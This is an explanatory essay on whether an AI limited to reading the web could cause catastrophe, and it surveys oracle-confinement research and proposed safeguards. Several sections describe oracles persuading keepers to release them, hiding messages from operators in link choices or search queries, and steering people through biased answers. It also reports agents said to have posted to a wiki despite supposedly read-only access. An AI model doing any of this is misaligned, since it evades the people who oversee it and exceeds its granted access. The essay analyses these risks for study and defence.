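# Whether an AI That Can Only Read the Web Could Cause a Catastrophe

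## The question and the terms it turns on

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field's early work dealt with machines that act on the physical world, such as robots. Many AI systems instead answer questions, summarise documents and look things up on the web. These systems have no bodies and are not connected to laboratories or weapons. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could still cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse.

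A common answer is that a computer without hands cannot kill anyone. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post about this debate, attributes much of the public's doubt to the fact that computers have no "arms and legs". *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay for people who keep meeting the objection, gives a longer version, in which an AI has few options unless someone puts it inside a robot, and would hardly turn on the humans who keep its servers and electricity running. Amodei and colleagues (2016) made a similar but more careful claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that systems that simply output a recommendation "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

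The usual reply is that human dictators also act through other people. No dictator could invade another country on his own, yet dictators do invade countries, a comparison that *Memetic Judo #2* credits to Karl von Wendt. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, made a similar point in remarks that MIT Sloan reported in 2023. He said that AI systems much smarter than people may be unable to pull levers themselves, but "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

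This reply defeats the objection as people usually put it, since it shows that hands are unnecessary, but it does not show that words are enough. A dictator has an army that already obeys him, and he can punish whoever refuses an order. The crime boss has associates who knew him before he went to prison. A program that answers a stranger's question starts with none of these advantages. The replies also tend to assume a more powerful system than the one at issue. Most of the routes in *Memetic Judo #2* (breaking into servers, opening accounts, moving money, sending fraudulent emails) require a system that can change things on other people's computers. *If Anyone Builds It* also assumes such a system when it remarks that an AI with direct use of the internet can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could. The narrower claim that an AI could work through the people who use it is the one that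 applies to a program that only reads and answers.

### Four arrangements

An *actuator* is a device through which a system moves or changes physical things, such as a robot arm, a valve or a missile launcher. An *information-only AI* affects the world only through the information it sends out. The label describes how people have set a program up, so the same program can be information-only at one company and not at another. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Alignment of Language Agents* that the line is fuzzy for their own closely related category, systems that act only by producing text, because anyone could connect the text output to an actuator.

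An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Every oracle is an information-only AI, but a program that sends out a news digest each morning is information-only without being an oracle, because it isn't answering questions.

A *human intermediary* is a person who carries out in the physical world what an AI's output suggests, knowingly or not. This could be a technician who follows a printed protocol without knowing what the product is for, or a man who asked for the protocol because he wants to poison a city. Much of the disagreement is about this person. Amodei and colleagues see the human who receives a recommendation as a safeguard, because that person can review it and decline. Hinton sees the same human as the system's means of acting in the physical world. Both descriptions are true of some people some of the time, so general arguments probably won't settle the matter.

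The danger also depends on what access the AI has. *Read-only access* is permission to read web pages but not to post, change or delete anything on the web. The AI may read a *stored copy* of the web, which involves no contact with outside servers, or it may have *live read access* and request each page from the outside server that holds it. *Write access* is permission to send messages, fill in forms, run code on outside systems or otherwise change them. Each of the two forms of read-only access can occur with or without human readers, which gives four arrangements.

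| Arrangement | Access to the web | What gets out |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stored copy | Nothing that anyone reads |
| B | Stored copy | Answers to people |
| C | Live read access | Answers to people, and page requests to outside servers |
| D | Write access | All of the above, plus messages, forms, code and other changes to outside systems |

Arrangement A is both harmless and useless because the machine's results never leave it, whether it works out a cure for malaria or a plan for a massacre. Nobody would pay to run it. A is also hard to maintain, because an owner who opens the log file to check whether the machine works becomes a reader, which turns the arrangement into B.

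Few people doubt that D, at the other end of the range, could be dangerous. A system with write access can attack computers and hire people. Computers run much of the world's machinery, so the system may be able to control machines that nobody meant it to control.

So the dispute is about B and C. In B, the AI can affect the world only through a human reader, which makes it the clearest test of whether words alone could cause a catastrophe. C is the more familiar case, a chatbot that looks up web pages before it answers. In C, the AI can also affect the world without a human reader, because each page request reaches a computer that somebody else runs, so a person who thinks B is safe may still have doubts about C.

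### How much harm

People who argue about this question often have different amounts of harm in mind. The objector in *Memetic Judo #2* denies that an AI confined to the internet could threaten human extinction, and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* answers sceptics who were also talking about extinction. A catastrophe can also mean millions of deaths, which is less harm than extinction but more than almost any disaster on record has caused.

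California's legislature set the bar far lower in Senate Bill 53, a law on large AI developers that passed into the statute book on 29 September 2025, by LegiScan's record. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a public collection of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion in damage to property also qualifies. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

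- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Words alone can satisfy the weapons clause, so the legislators evidently thought a model could contribute to a catastrophe, as they defined it, by telling someone how to cause one. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes mostly describes a system with write access, but a person can commit extortion or theft by false pretences just by talking, so arrangement B is not clearly outside that clause.

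The law also excludes information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" without the help of foundation models, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The exclusion would cover a system that repeats a dangerous web page, but probably not one that draws on forty pages to write a procedure found on none of them and corrects two errors in the process, though "substantially similar" is open to interpretation.

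A million deaths is 20,000 times the Californian threshold of fifty, and extinction, with about eight billion people alive, is some 8,000 times a million. The answer to the question can therefore easily be "yes" at one threshold and "no" at the next. If a trained chemist got past an obstacle with a chatbot's help and released a nerve agent in a railway station, killing sixty people, that would meet the Californian definition, provided the help was material and the chemist could not have found it elsewhere. The death toll would still be nowhere near millions. A pathogen that killed five million people would be a catastrophe by any standard, but extinction would require that nobody survived anywhere.

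An event that kills millions of people may still fall outside Senate Bill 53. If a head of government followed an AI adviser's bad advice into a conventional war that killed two million people, the bill arguably wouldn't cover it, because the adviser helped with no weapon on the list, a human made the decision, and no one lost control of the system. Evidence about the Californian threshold therefore addresses a different and mostly easier question, and applying it to millions of deaths requires further argument.

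### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that an AI with read-only access could cause a catastrophe comes down to four premises.

1. **Output.** A system that can only read still sends something out, in its requests or its answers.
2. **Direction.** What it sends tends towards harm, through an aim of its own or a user's.
3. **Use.** People act on it.
4. **Means.** Those people can reach physical means sufficient for a catastrophe, and information was what they lacked.

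The output premise is false in arrangement A and true by definition in B and C. It is hard to dispute, but the everyday objection works only if one forgets it. The other premises are open to doubt, and how much depends on whose aim is being pursued.

A user who wants to kill a great many people supplies the direction himself and will act on a useful answer without being persuaded, so the argument depends almost entirely on means. It depends on whether he can get what he needs and whether a lack of knowledge was what held him back. If he also lacks money, materials or manual skill, even perfect instructions may not bring him much closer to succeeding.

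In another version of the argument, the system has a harmful aim of its own and the user wishes nobody any harm. Anyone making this version has to explain where the aim came from and why a decent person would carry it out. Kenton and colleagues partly answer the first question. They study systems that produce deceptive or manipulative language their designers never wanted, because the designers made a mistake in specifying the training data or the training process. They deliberately set malicious users aside, so their work applies to this version of the argument and hardly at all to the version with the would-be killer.

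All the premises have to hold together, for the same output and the same people, which makes the argument look fragile. But the conclusion is only that such a system *could* cause a catastrophe, and a widely used system gets many chances. If the premises all held in one conversation in a million, and conversations were independent of one another, the chance of at least one such conversation in a million would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A shortage of some essential material blocks every would-be killer at once, and if information alone brings nobody within reach of the means, even a billion conversations will not lead to a catastrophe. Having many users makes it likelier that somebody acts on a harmful answer, but does much less to make it likelier that they can get the means.

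The set-up behind the argument is older than today's chatbots. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a confined oracle in *Thinking inside the box*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Minds and Machines*. As Kenton and colleagues summarise the assumptions, the oracle is boxed, meaning it runs on one piece of hardware in one place. Its keepers can reset it, it gets its background information through a read-only module, and it is at least as intelligent as a human. This is very nearly arrangement B. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that such a limited AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but "still remains potentially dangerous".

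A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasons. A very capable oracle might persuade its keepers to release it, or give them a brilliant technology with a hidden trap. It might also become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off. The paper still defends building oracles, partly because confinement at least denies the system a manufacturing base. It also argues that people who agree on little else could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. With an AI that acted for itself, each faction would want to build in its own values. The 2012 verdict is thus a comparison, and someone who accepts it can still think an oracle is much the better thing to build.

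It is less clear how far the verdict applies to existing systems. The companion paper compares the oracle to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people working together at high speed, and invites readers to imagine what they would try in its place. This relies on intuition about a kind of mind nobody has encountered. Kenton and colleagues dropped the assumption of human or greater intelligence to discuss existing systems. They considered the worry that a sufficiently intelligent system might manipulate its gatekeepers into giving it actuators, which would turn B into something like D, but they also judged text-only systems arguably safer than ones that act physically. The companion paper mostly surveys ways to control an oracle, and Kenton and colleagues write mostly about how designers' mistakes lead to bad behaviour. Neither discussion settles whether the people who read the output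 could then obtain anything capable of killing millions.

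## What read-only access to the web means

A chatbot in arrangement C sends page requests as well as answers, so the output premise holds even if we ignore the answers. How much this matters depends on what a request can cause the receiving server to do.

The program that fetches a page is the *client*, and the computer that holds the page is the *server*. The client sends a short message that consists mainly of a method, usually GET, and an address. Software on the server does whatever its programmers wrote it to do with the message and returns a reply, normally the page. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that fixes what these messages mean, defines GET as a request for the current version of whatever the address identifies. On many sites, the address is the location of a file and the reply is a copy of that file. On many others, the address starts a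 program, which may create a new page and change some records while it runs. The reply can look the same either way, so the client often can't tell which kind of site it has reached.

### Safe methods

The standard classes GET as a *safe* method, meaning that a program using it "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Rose (2017) quoted those words from the standard's previous edition on its maintainers' mailing list and pointed out that they leave this judgment to the client alone. The definition therefore concerns what the client asks for, and the protocol does not stop a programmer from writing a site on which GET deletes a photograph or places an order.

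Almost every site makes trivial changes when it is read. Mozilla's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, says that a server may alter its own state even in response to a safe request, for instance by keeping logs or statistics. A larger change breaks the convention, and whoever wrote the site is at fault, but the client cannot prevent the change and often cannot predict it.

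The standard provides other methods for deliberate changes, above all POST, which a browser typically sends when somebody submits a form. The obvious way to give an AI read-only access is to let its browsing tool send GET requests and block POST requests. This takes some care, because many pages contain scripts that send their own requests. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* reports that Google's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for its search engine, send a small number of DELETE requests, triggered by scripts on the pages. A tool that blocks everything except GET keeps an AI from changing things on a site if its programmers followed the convention, but prevents far fewer changes if they didn't.

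Fetching a web page can delete data if the site is built to delete something when a link is followed. This caused problems in May 2005, when Google had just released its Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing faster by fetching the pages behind a page's links before the user clicked them. *Google Web Accelerator* (Fried, 2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, explained that the program was in effect clicking every link, including the ones for deleting things. *Potential Problems with Google Web Accelerator* (Freitag) reproduces a passage from the post saying that users of Backpack, the company's online organiser, had begun to report that their pages were "disappearing". Sites could ask users to confirm a deletion, but the confirmation box was only a script in the browser, and the accelerator ignored it.

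Nobody at Google had meant to delete anything, and developers argued over whose fault it was. Sivonen (2005) insisted on a web standards mailing list that the applications that changed data on GET were broken, not the accelerator. Backpack's developer, DHH, agreed in a 7 May post titled *Google* that POST was the better method, and he had switched Backpack to it the day before. He added that people will "route around" a standard that doesn't let them do what they need to do. Under the standard at the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything other than retrieve, and Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that the official definition of this phrase in internet standards allows exceptions.

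Even if Sivonen was right, whether a reader that keeps to the rules is harmless still depends on the work of every programmer whose site it visits. Google did take a precaution. *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005), a message to WordPress developers that October, quotes the company as saying that the program skipped encrypted pages and any address with a question mark, which usually introduces data for a program to work on. But this meant guessing from an address what a site's software would do, and an address that ends in "/photos/17/delete" contains no question mark.

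The accident is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, though. As Willison noted, the accelerator fetched links inside password-protected applications, so it made its requests with a logged-in user's rights. A search engine's crawler mostly reads pages without logging in and rarely finds a working delete link. Crawlers have also been fetching much of the public web for decades, so a site that anyone can wreck by following its links is unlikely to stay that way for long. "Read-only access" can mean reading without logging in, which is safer for these reasons, or reading through a user's logged-in browser, which has the same problem as the accelerator.

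A page request could directly cause a catastrophe only if someone had connected a machine capable of killing millions to the public web, left it without a password and made it respond to an ordinary link. It's possible that some waterworks has a controller this badly built. But the result would probably be a local disaster, and a web crawler, which follows links automatically, might well have triggered it already.

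### What the choice of a link can carry

The accelerator also annoyed site owners who had lost nothing. Gruber (2005) complained that it would ruin their visitor statistics, because their servers would count pages that users never opened. Servers commonly record the time of each request, the address requested and the client's network address. So an AI that changes nothing on a site still leaves the owner a list of what it read and in what order, and it can determine what goes on that list if it can choose which links to follow.

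The capacity of such a list is easy to work out. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a page has 50 links and the AI is free to follow any of them, its choice can carry

log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits.

One hundred independent choices among 50 links can carry about 564 bits. Computers commonly store plain English text at eight bits a character, so this is about 70 characters, or one short sentence. A more compact code could fit 100 characters by using each of the 50 links to stand for one of the 26 letters, ten digits or 14 punctuation marks.

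That is a ceiling, and it assumes that all 50 links would serve equally well for the task the AI is supposed to be doing. If the task is to find the boiling point of ethanol and only two of the links lead there, a choice between those two carries a single bit. The AI could follow the other 48, but anyone who checked its browsing might wonder why. The capacity falls quickly as the number of plausible links shrinks:

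| Links that would serve equally well | Bits per choice | Bits in 100 choices | Characters at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.64 | 564 | 70 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 332 | 41 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Search queries can carry far more information than link choices. A query is free text, so one query of 70 characters can convey the same sentence as the hundred link choices, and it needs no code. The label "safe" doesn't limit how much a request can contain, either. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, defines a method that is "explicitly safe" but sends content to the server in the request body, as POST does. The standard's definition of safety covers changes on the server but not secrecy.

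Information sent this way has no effect until a person or program picks it out of a server's log and acts on it. The recipient would have to see the requests in order, which is impossible if the 50 links lead to 50 sites with different owners. The recipient would also have to know that there was a message and how to decode it. An ordinary site owner reading the log would see a visitor interested in gardening. Somebody who had agreed on a code with the AI beforehand could read the message. Another copy of the same AI might conceivably work out the code without prior agreement, though that is speculation.

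A message sent through page requests can cause harm only if it arrives and its recipient acts on it. A user who wants help with a poison doesn't need this channel, because he can read the answer on his screen. The channel matters mostly if the argument assumes that the system has a harmful aim of its own. If its operators check every answer but not every page request, it can use the requests to send messages they don't see.

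### WebGPT and the burden of proof

OpenAI published work on live read access as early as 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes training versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on a page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. The software ignored any other text the model produced, but still counted it towards a limit of 100 actions in the main tests. A model that used all 100 actions to choose among 50 links would have reached the 564 bits calculated above.

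The paper's short discussion of live access begins with the example of a model that can fill in forms. Such a model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for any claim it made. Some versions of the model learned by reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and the people who rated the answers were told to look for trustworthy references. A model that stumbled on the Wikipedia trick would therefore probably learn to repeat it, even if no human had shown it how. The harmful tendency would come from the scoring, without anyone intending harm.

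Nakano and colleagues nonetheless rated the risk from WebGPT's own side effects "very low", because the browser allowed only search queries and existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to get round that restriction. The Web Accelerator weakens the first reason somewhat, since it too only followed existing links. The second reason mattered more. The researchers grant that a capable enough system could gain more access than its designers gave it, and the work they cite on this point is a science-fiction novel, Max Harms's *Crystal Society*, which suggests how little evidence anyone had in 2021.

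A judgment that web access is safe because a model is weak stops holding as models improve. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the burden of proof for the safety of giving models web access should rise with their capabilities, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and alert its supervisors if it does.

Five years later, far more capable systems tested the restriction. According to NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki*, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) with supposedly read-only access left between 15,000 and 18,000 posts on a dormant public wiki in May and June 2026. Four researchers reported this on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

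The effect was far from catastrophic. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters report by Satter and Seetharaman, places the behaviour short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. The harm it describes to the wiki is the hours its operator spent cleaning up. It is also unclear whether the agents were meant to have read-only access. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents "wrote to several internet sites" but does not specify what access they were supposed to have. In the Reuters report, the researchers who found the posts give the read-only rule as the likely explanation.

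If they are right, OpenAI had set up arrangement C, but the agents behaved as in arrangement D although nobody had granted them write access. "Read-only" describes what a system's owners intend to allow, and only a test can show what the system can do. For a strong model, the burden of proof in the WebGPT paper would require at least such a test.

### Stored copy and live access

All the difficulties so far come from requests that reach outside servers, and an AI reading a stored copy of the web sends no such requests. A crawler made them when it collected the copy, perhaps months earlier, and the AI cannot affect them now. Site owners don't learn which links the AI follows, and a delete link in the copy leads to a saved page or to nothing. This is arrangement B, where the output premise depends entirely on the answers that people read.

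This holds only if the copy is self-contained. A saved page often refers to pictures on the original server, which a connected browser will fetch when it opens the page, so the machine should have no internet connection. The AI must also have no say in what goes into the next copy. If it can list missing pages for a crawler to collect overnight, its choices reach outside servers a few hours late, and the arrangement is live read access with a delay. A search engine falls between a saved copy and live access. It answers from its own index, so the owners of the pages in the results need not learn of the search, but the company that runs the engine receives the text of every query.

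A stored copy also goes out of date. Nakano and colleagues cited up-to-date answers as the benefit of live access, and last month's snapshot can't answer a question about yesterday's earthquake. For questions about chemistry or history, a copy a few months old is nearly as good as the live web. Much of what a would-be poisoner might want to know has been in print for decades, so limiting an AI to a stored copy would do little to keep it from him.

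## How an answer can change the world, and whether a system would aim at that

An AI's answer can affect the world by changing what its reader buys, signs or builds, just as a human consultant's advice can. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that predicts the price of a share one week ahead. Traders who learn of the prediction take it into account, and their trades may move the price enough to make the prediction wrong.

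People's reactions to a prediction can also make it come true. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may go bankrupt as a result. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the chance of the predicted event through people's reactions to it. Such predictions bear on the direction premise as well as the output premise, because training can push a system towards harmful ones even if neither the system nor its builders have a harmful aim.

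### A forecast that causes what it predicts

Suppose a bank asks an oracle whether a certain firm will fail this year, and publishes the answer, which must be either "solvent" or "doomed". If the answer is "solvent", lenders stay calm and the firm has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the answer is "doomed", lenders demand their money back and the chance rises to 95 per cent. (All the numbers about firms in this example are invented.) The bank scores the oracle on accuracy alone, and each time adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

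The training pushes the oracle towards "doomed" because that answer is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for "solvent". As a result, about 85 of every hundred such firms go under when they would otherwise have survived, even though the bank only wanted accurate forecasts. The oracle doesn't need any representation of lenders or panic for this to happen, because one answer only has to score higher than the other.

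The lenders' reaction has to be very strong for this to happen. If a firm's chance of failure is *s* after "solvent" and *d* after "doomed", then "doomed" scores higher only if *d* is greater than 1 − *s*. If the panic brought down only 80 per cent of the firms, "solvent" would score higher and the oracle would learn to give that answer. For a sounder firm, with a 2 per cent chance of failing after "solvent", "doomed" would score higher only if it brought the firm down more than 98 per cent of the time. The same scoring can also protect a firm, because it favours whichever answer is more likely to come true once given, whether the outcome is good or bad.

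Asking for a percentage instead of a word doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of failing if its lenders stay calm and a 95 per cent chance if they panic, and they panic if the published forecast is 50 per cent or more. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 95 per cent are then both honest, in the sense that each is correct once published. Such forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the gap between the forecast and the result, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, and a lower score is better. The average score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10 per cent forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the 95 per cent forecast, so the scoring still favours the forecast that causes the panic and probably ruins the firm.

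A performative prediction could in principle cause a catastrophe. If generals trusted an oracle and it predicted a nuclear attack by a rival, they might strike first and start the war. Firms fail every day, so an oracle that forecasts bankruptcies has thousands of chances to learn that predicting failure is rewarded, but nobody can train an oracle on thousands of nuclear wars. It would have to carry over a habit of making self-fulfilling predictions from more ordinary forecasts, or arrive at one by reasoning about how people would react. The bankruptcy example gives no evidence that it would do either.

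Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They say a system has an *intervention incentive* on some part of the world if controlling that part would raise the best score the system could expect. After removing any arrows that carry information of no use to the system's decision, they prove that a diagram allows for such an incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from that part of the world to the score. When an oracle's score depends on whether the firm fails, an arrow runs from the firm to the score. The incentive exists even in the milder panic, because an oracle that controlled the firm's fate could be right every time. The numbers affect only whether the harmful answer scores higher. The oracle can act on the incentive only if another arrow runs from its answer to the firm. Removing either arrow would solve the problem, but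 the oracle needs a score to learn and readers to be useful.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) found a way to remove one arrow at a time. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows.

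1. The operators ask a question whose answer a machine will later be able to check. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*, and they make it rare.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and gives the oracle a score.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a score of zero whatever it answered. The operators switch it off and only then read the answer.

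The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value of the quantity being predicted, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning the oracle gets the best expected score by answering with the expected value of *F*. (The negative of the squared error is one such rule.) Since the answer affects the reward only when it is erased, the answer with the highest expected reward is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

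Suppose the firm also has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the bank publishes nothing. The two answers then score very differently under the two methods.

| Answer | Right if people read it | Right if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "Solvent" | 90% | 90% |
| "Doomed" | 95% | 10% |

The counterfactual oracle is scored only in the situation in the last column, so it answers "solvent". In the many cases where the answer is not erased, the bank publishes it, the lenders stay calm and the firm fails only 10 per cent of the time. As Everitt and colleagues put it, the system lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

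The design removes the reason to choose a harmful answer, but the oracle can still give one. Suppose a weaker firm would fail 60 per cent of the time if the bank published nothing. "Doomed" is then the more accurate answer even when nobody reads it, so the oracle gives it, and lenders who read it raise the chance of failure to 95 per cent. The answer was correct for a world in which nobody read it, but publishing it ruins some firms that would have survived. Somebody at the bank has to consider that risk before publishing.

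The counterfactual oracle's answers are also less accurate about the world in which people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, a company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6, and was forecast to make 6, made 7.8. The network learned only from erased answers. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because publishing a correct forecast of what a company would otherwise have made raised the company's profit by 30 per cent.

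The other drawbacks are practical. A machine must be able to check the answer, and somebody must make sure there is an outcome to check it against. An oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment will work learns nothing unless doctors try the treatment after an erasure. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. After an erasure, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. A government that needed the forecast would have to go without it, and the more the question mattered, the more tempted it would be to ask again.

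A commenter on *Oracle paper*, a forum post about the design, raised a stranger difficulty. If some answers would help to free every later oracle, an oracle might treat its own choice of such an answer as evidence that an earlier oracle chose one too. Choosing that answer would then raise its estimate of its own chance of release, even though the choice would not affect that chance. This applies only to a very capable system that reasons in this way, but it is a fair objection to Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim, because they set out to make their design safe against arbitrarily capable systems.

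### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks its answer from a list people wrote beforehand. A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), little more than one character of ordinary text. That is too few to hold a persuasive speech or the recipe for a nerve agent. The operators try to estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm, and keep every answer shorter.

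If the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, the operators can ask which share will do best next week and score the answer by that share's rank, from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst, with the rest evenly spaced in between. The design also works for questions that no machine could check. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, a funder can pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, which can be an entirely subjective judgment.

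The design mainly gives up originality. The oracle can pick the best of a thousand candidate drugs, but it can't propose one that isn't on the list or explain its choice. For many purposes, new ideas and explanations are most of what people would want from a very capable AI.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't help the firm either. A choice between "solvent" and "doomed" carries only one bit, and it was enough to bankrupt 85 firms in a hundred. Limiting the length of an answer guards against complicated messages, but a self-fulfilling forecast can be one word long. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem, which arises because people always read what a low-bandwidth oracle produces. They recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, which means that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The question about the firm fails this condition,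 because "solvent" is best if the oracle stays silent and "doomed" is best if it speaks. But operators can apply the condition only if they already know roughly how people would react to each answer.

### Steering with yes and no

The shortest useful list of answers is yes and no. According to one argument, allowing a superintelligent oracle even these two answers would be unsafe. Any plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and each yes or no can stand for one digit. So the oracle could answer honestly until its users trusted it completely, and then pass them a harmful plan one digit at a time.

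A user who wants a plan can get it through yes/no answers by asking whether its first binary digit is a one, then asking about each digit in turn. Instructions of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, take 8,000 answers, or less than six days at one question a minute. A yes/no limit therefore only slows a determined user, unless the operators also limit the number of questions. Users who don't want a plan would instead ask whether a bridge will hold or a drug is safe, and the answers would convey no hidden instructions because nobody would be decoding them.

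A more plausible version involves no code. People act on each answer, and the effects add up. If each of 20 yes/no questions depends on the answer to the one before, the answers can lead to any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end points. If a ministry let an oracle decide, over a long series of questions, which laboratories to license, whom to put in charge and which warnings to ignore, the result might be one that nobody would have approved at the outset.

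The million end points are less alarming than they sound, because the ministry writes the questions and the oracle can choose only among the options they contain. Steering also requires some wrong answers, which people can catch. If inspectors independently checked one answer in ten, the chance that they would miss all of 50 false answers would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. But checking fails when the honest probability is near 50 per cent, because no inspector can show that a "yes" was biased, and a long series of such answers may be enough to steer the outcome.

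It would help to know how well people notice bad advice from a system that is much better than they are. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which some chess oracles would try to help a player and others would try to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was advising them. Chess suits this experiment because programs far stronger than any human already exist and a lost game harms nobody. However, a ministry taking advice from an oracle may not have as clear an idea of success as a chess player does.

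Steering over many questions also requires a goal that extends beyond each question. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that a low-bandwidth oracle's score depend only on its next answer. They apply the same caution to oracles used together. Suppose the longest safe message is 5 bits and a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but if the operators can judge only the combined result, the halves may form a dangerous message that neither oracle could have sent alone. The operators avoid this danger if they can check and score each half before asking for the next.

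### Whether a system would have a reason

The yes/no argument shows that a system could pursue a harmful aim through very small answers, but it doesn't show where the aim would come from. The same gap appears in arrangement C. One example is an oracle that recommends shares and may request pages from Wikipedia to inform itself. People who find this dangerous suggest that the oracle might find a security flaw in Wikipedia's servers and escape through it, or send queries designed to attract a moderator's attention and persuade the moderator to free it by force.

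A sceptic can answer with the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could place its stones to spell out a death threat, and a frightened opponent might resign. These moves would be legal, but AlphaGo never plays them, and more computing power or a larger board would not change that. The program searches for good moves in a model of the game, which contains stones and positions but no opponent who could be frightened. On this view, an oracle likewise searches for answers in its model of the world, and a flaw in a real server doesn't affect the search unless the model includes it. Having a channel to the outside does not give a system a reason to use it, and people who assume otherwise may be picturing a clever human prisoner.

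Drexler, an engineer who has written about nanotechnology and AI, similarly criticizes the field of AI safety as a whole for assuming, without examining the idea, that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. Evolution shaped animals through a struggle to survive and reproduce, but AI systems have no such history.

*Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that any powerful oracle needs goals of some kind in order to think at all, because it must decide what to learn, which lines of thought to pursue, and which of a vast number of possible answers to give. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry, goes further and describes an oracle that might convert all the matter around it into computer hardware, killing everyone, because more computing power would help it answer accurately. The essay is probably right that hard thinking involves something like a search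 for good results. But AlphaGo also searches hard, and it searches only over moves in Go. For the wiki entry's catastrophe to happen, the system must also represent its own hardware as a thing in the world that its outputs could expand, and its training must have favoured outputs that expand it.

The comparison with AlphaGo also has a weakness, because AlphaGo learned from records of games and from playing against itself, so it never trained against an opponent it could frighten. Had it trained against accurate simulations of human players who sometimes resigned in fear, it might well have learned to threaten them. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text about people, including how people deceive and intimidate one another. This knowledge, which AlphaGo lacked, makes manipulation possible for them, but it doesn't show that their training rewards it.

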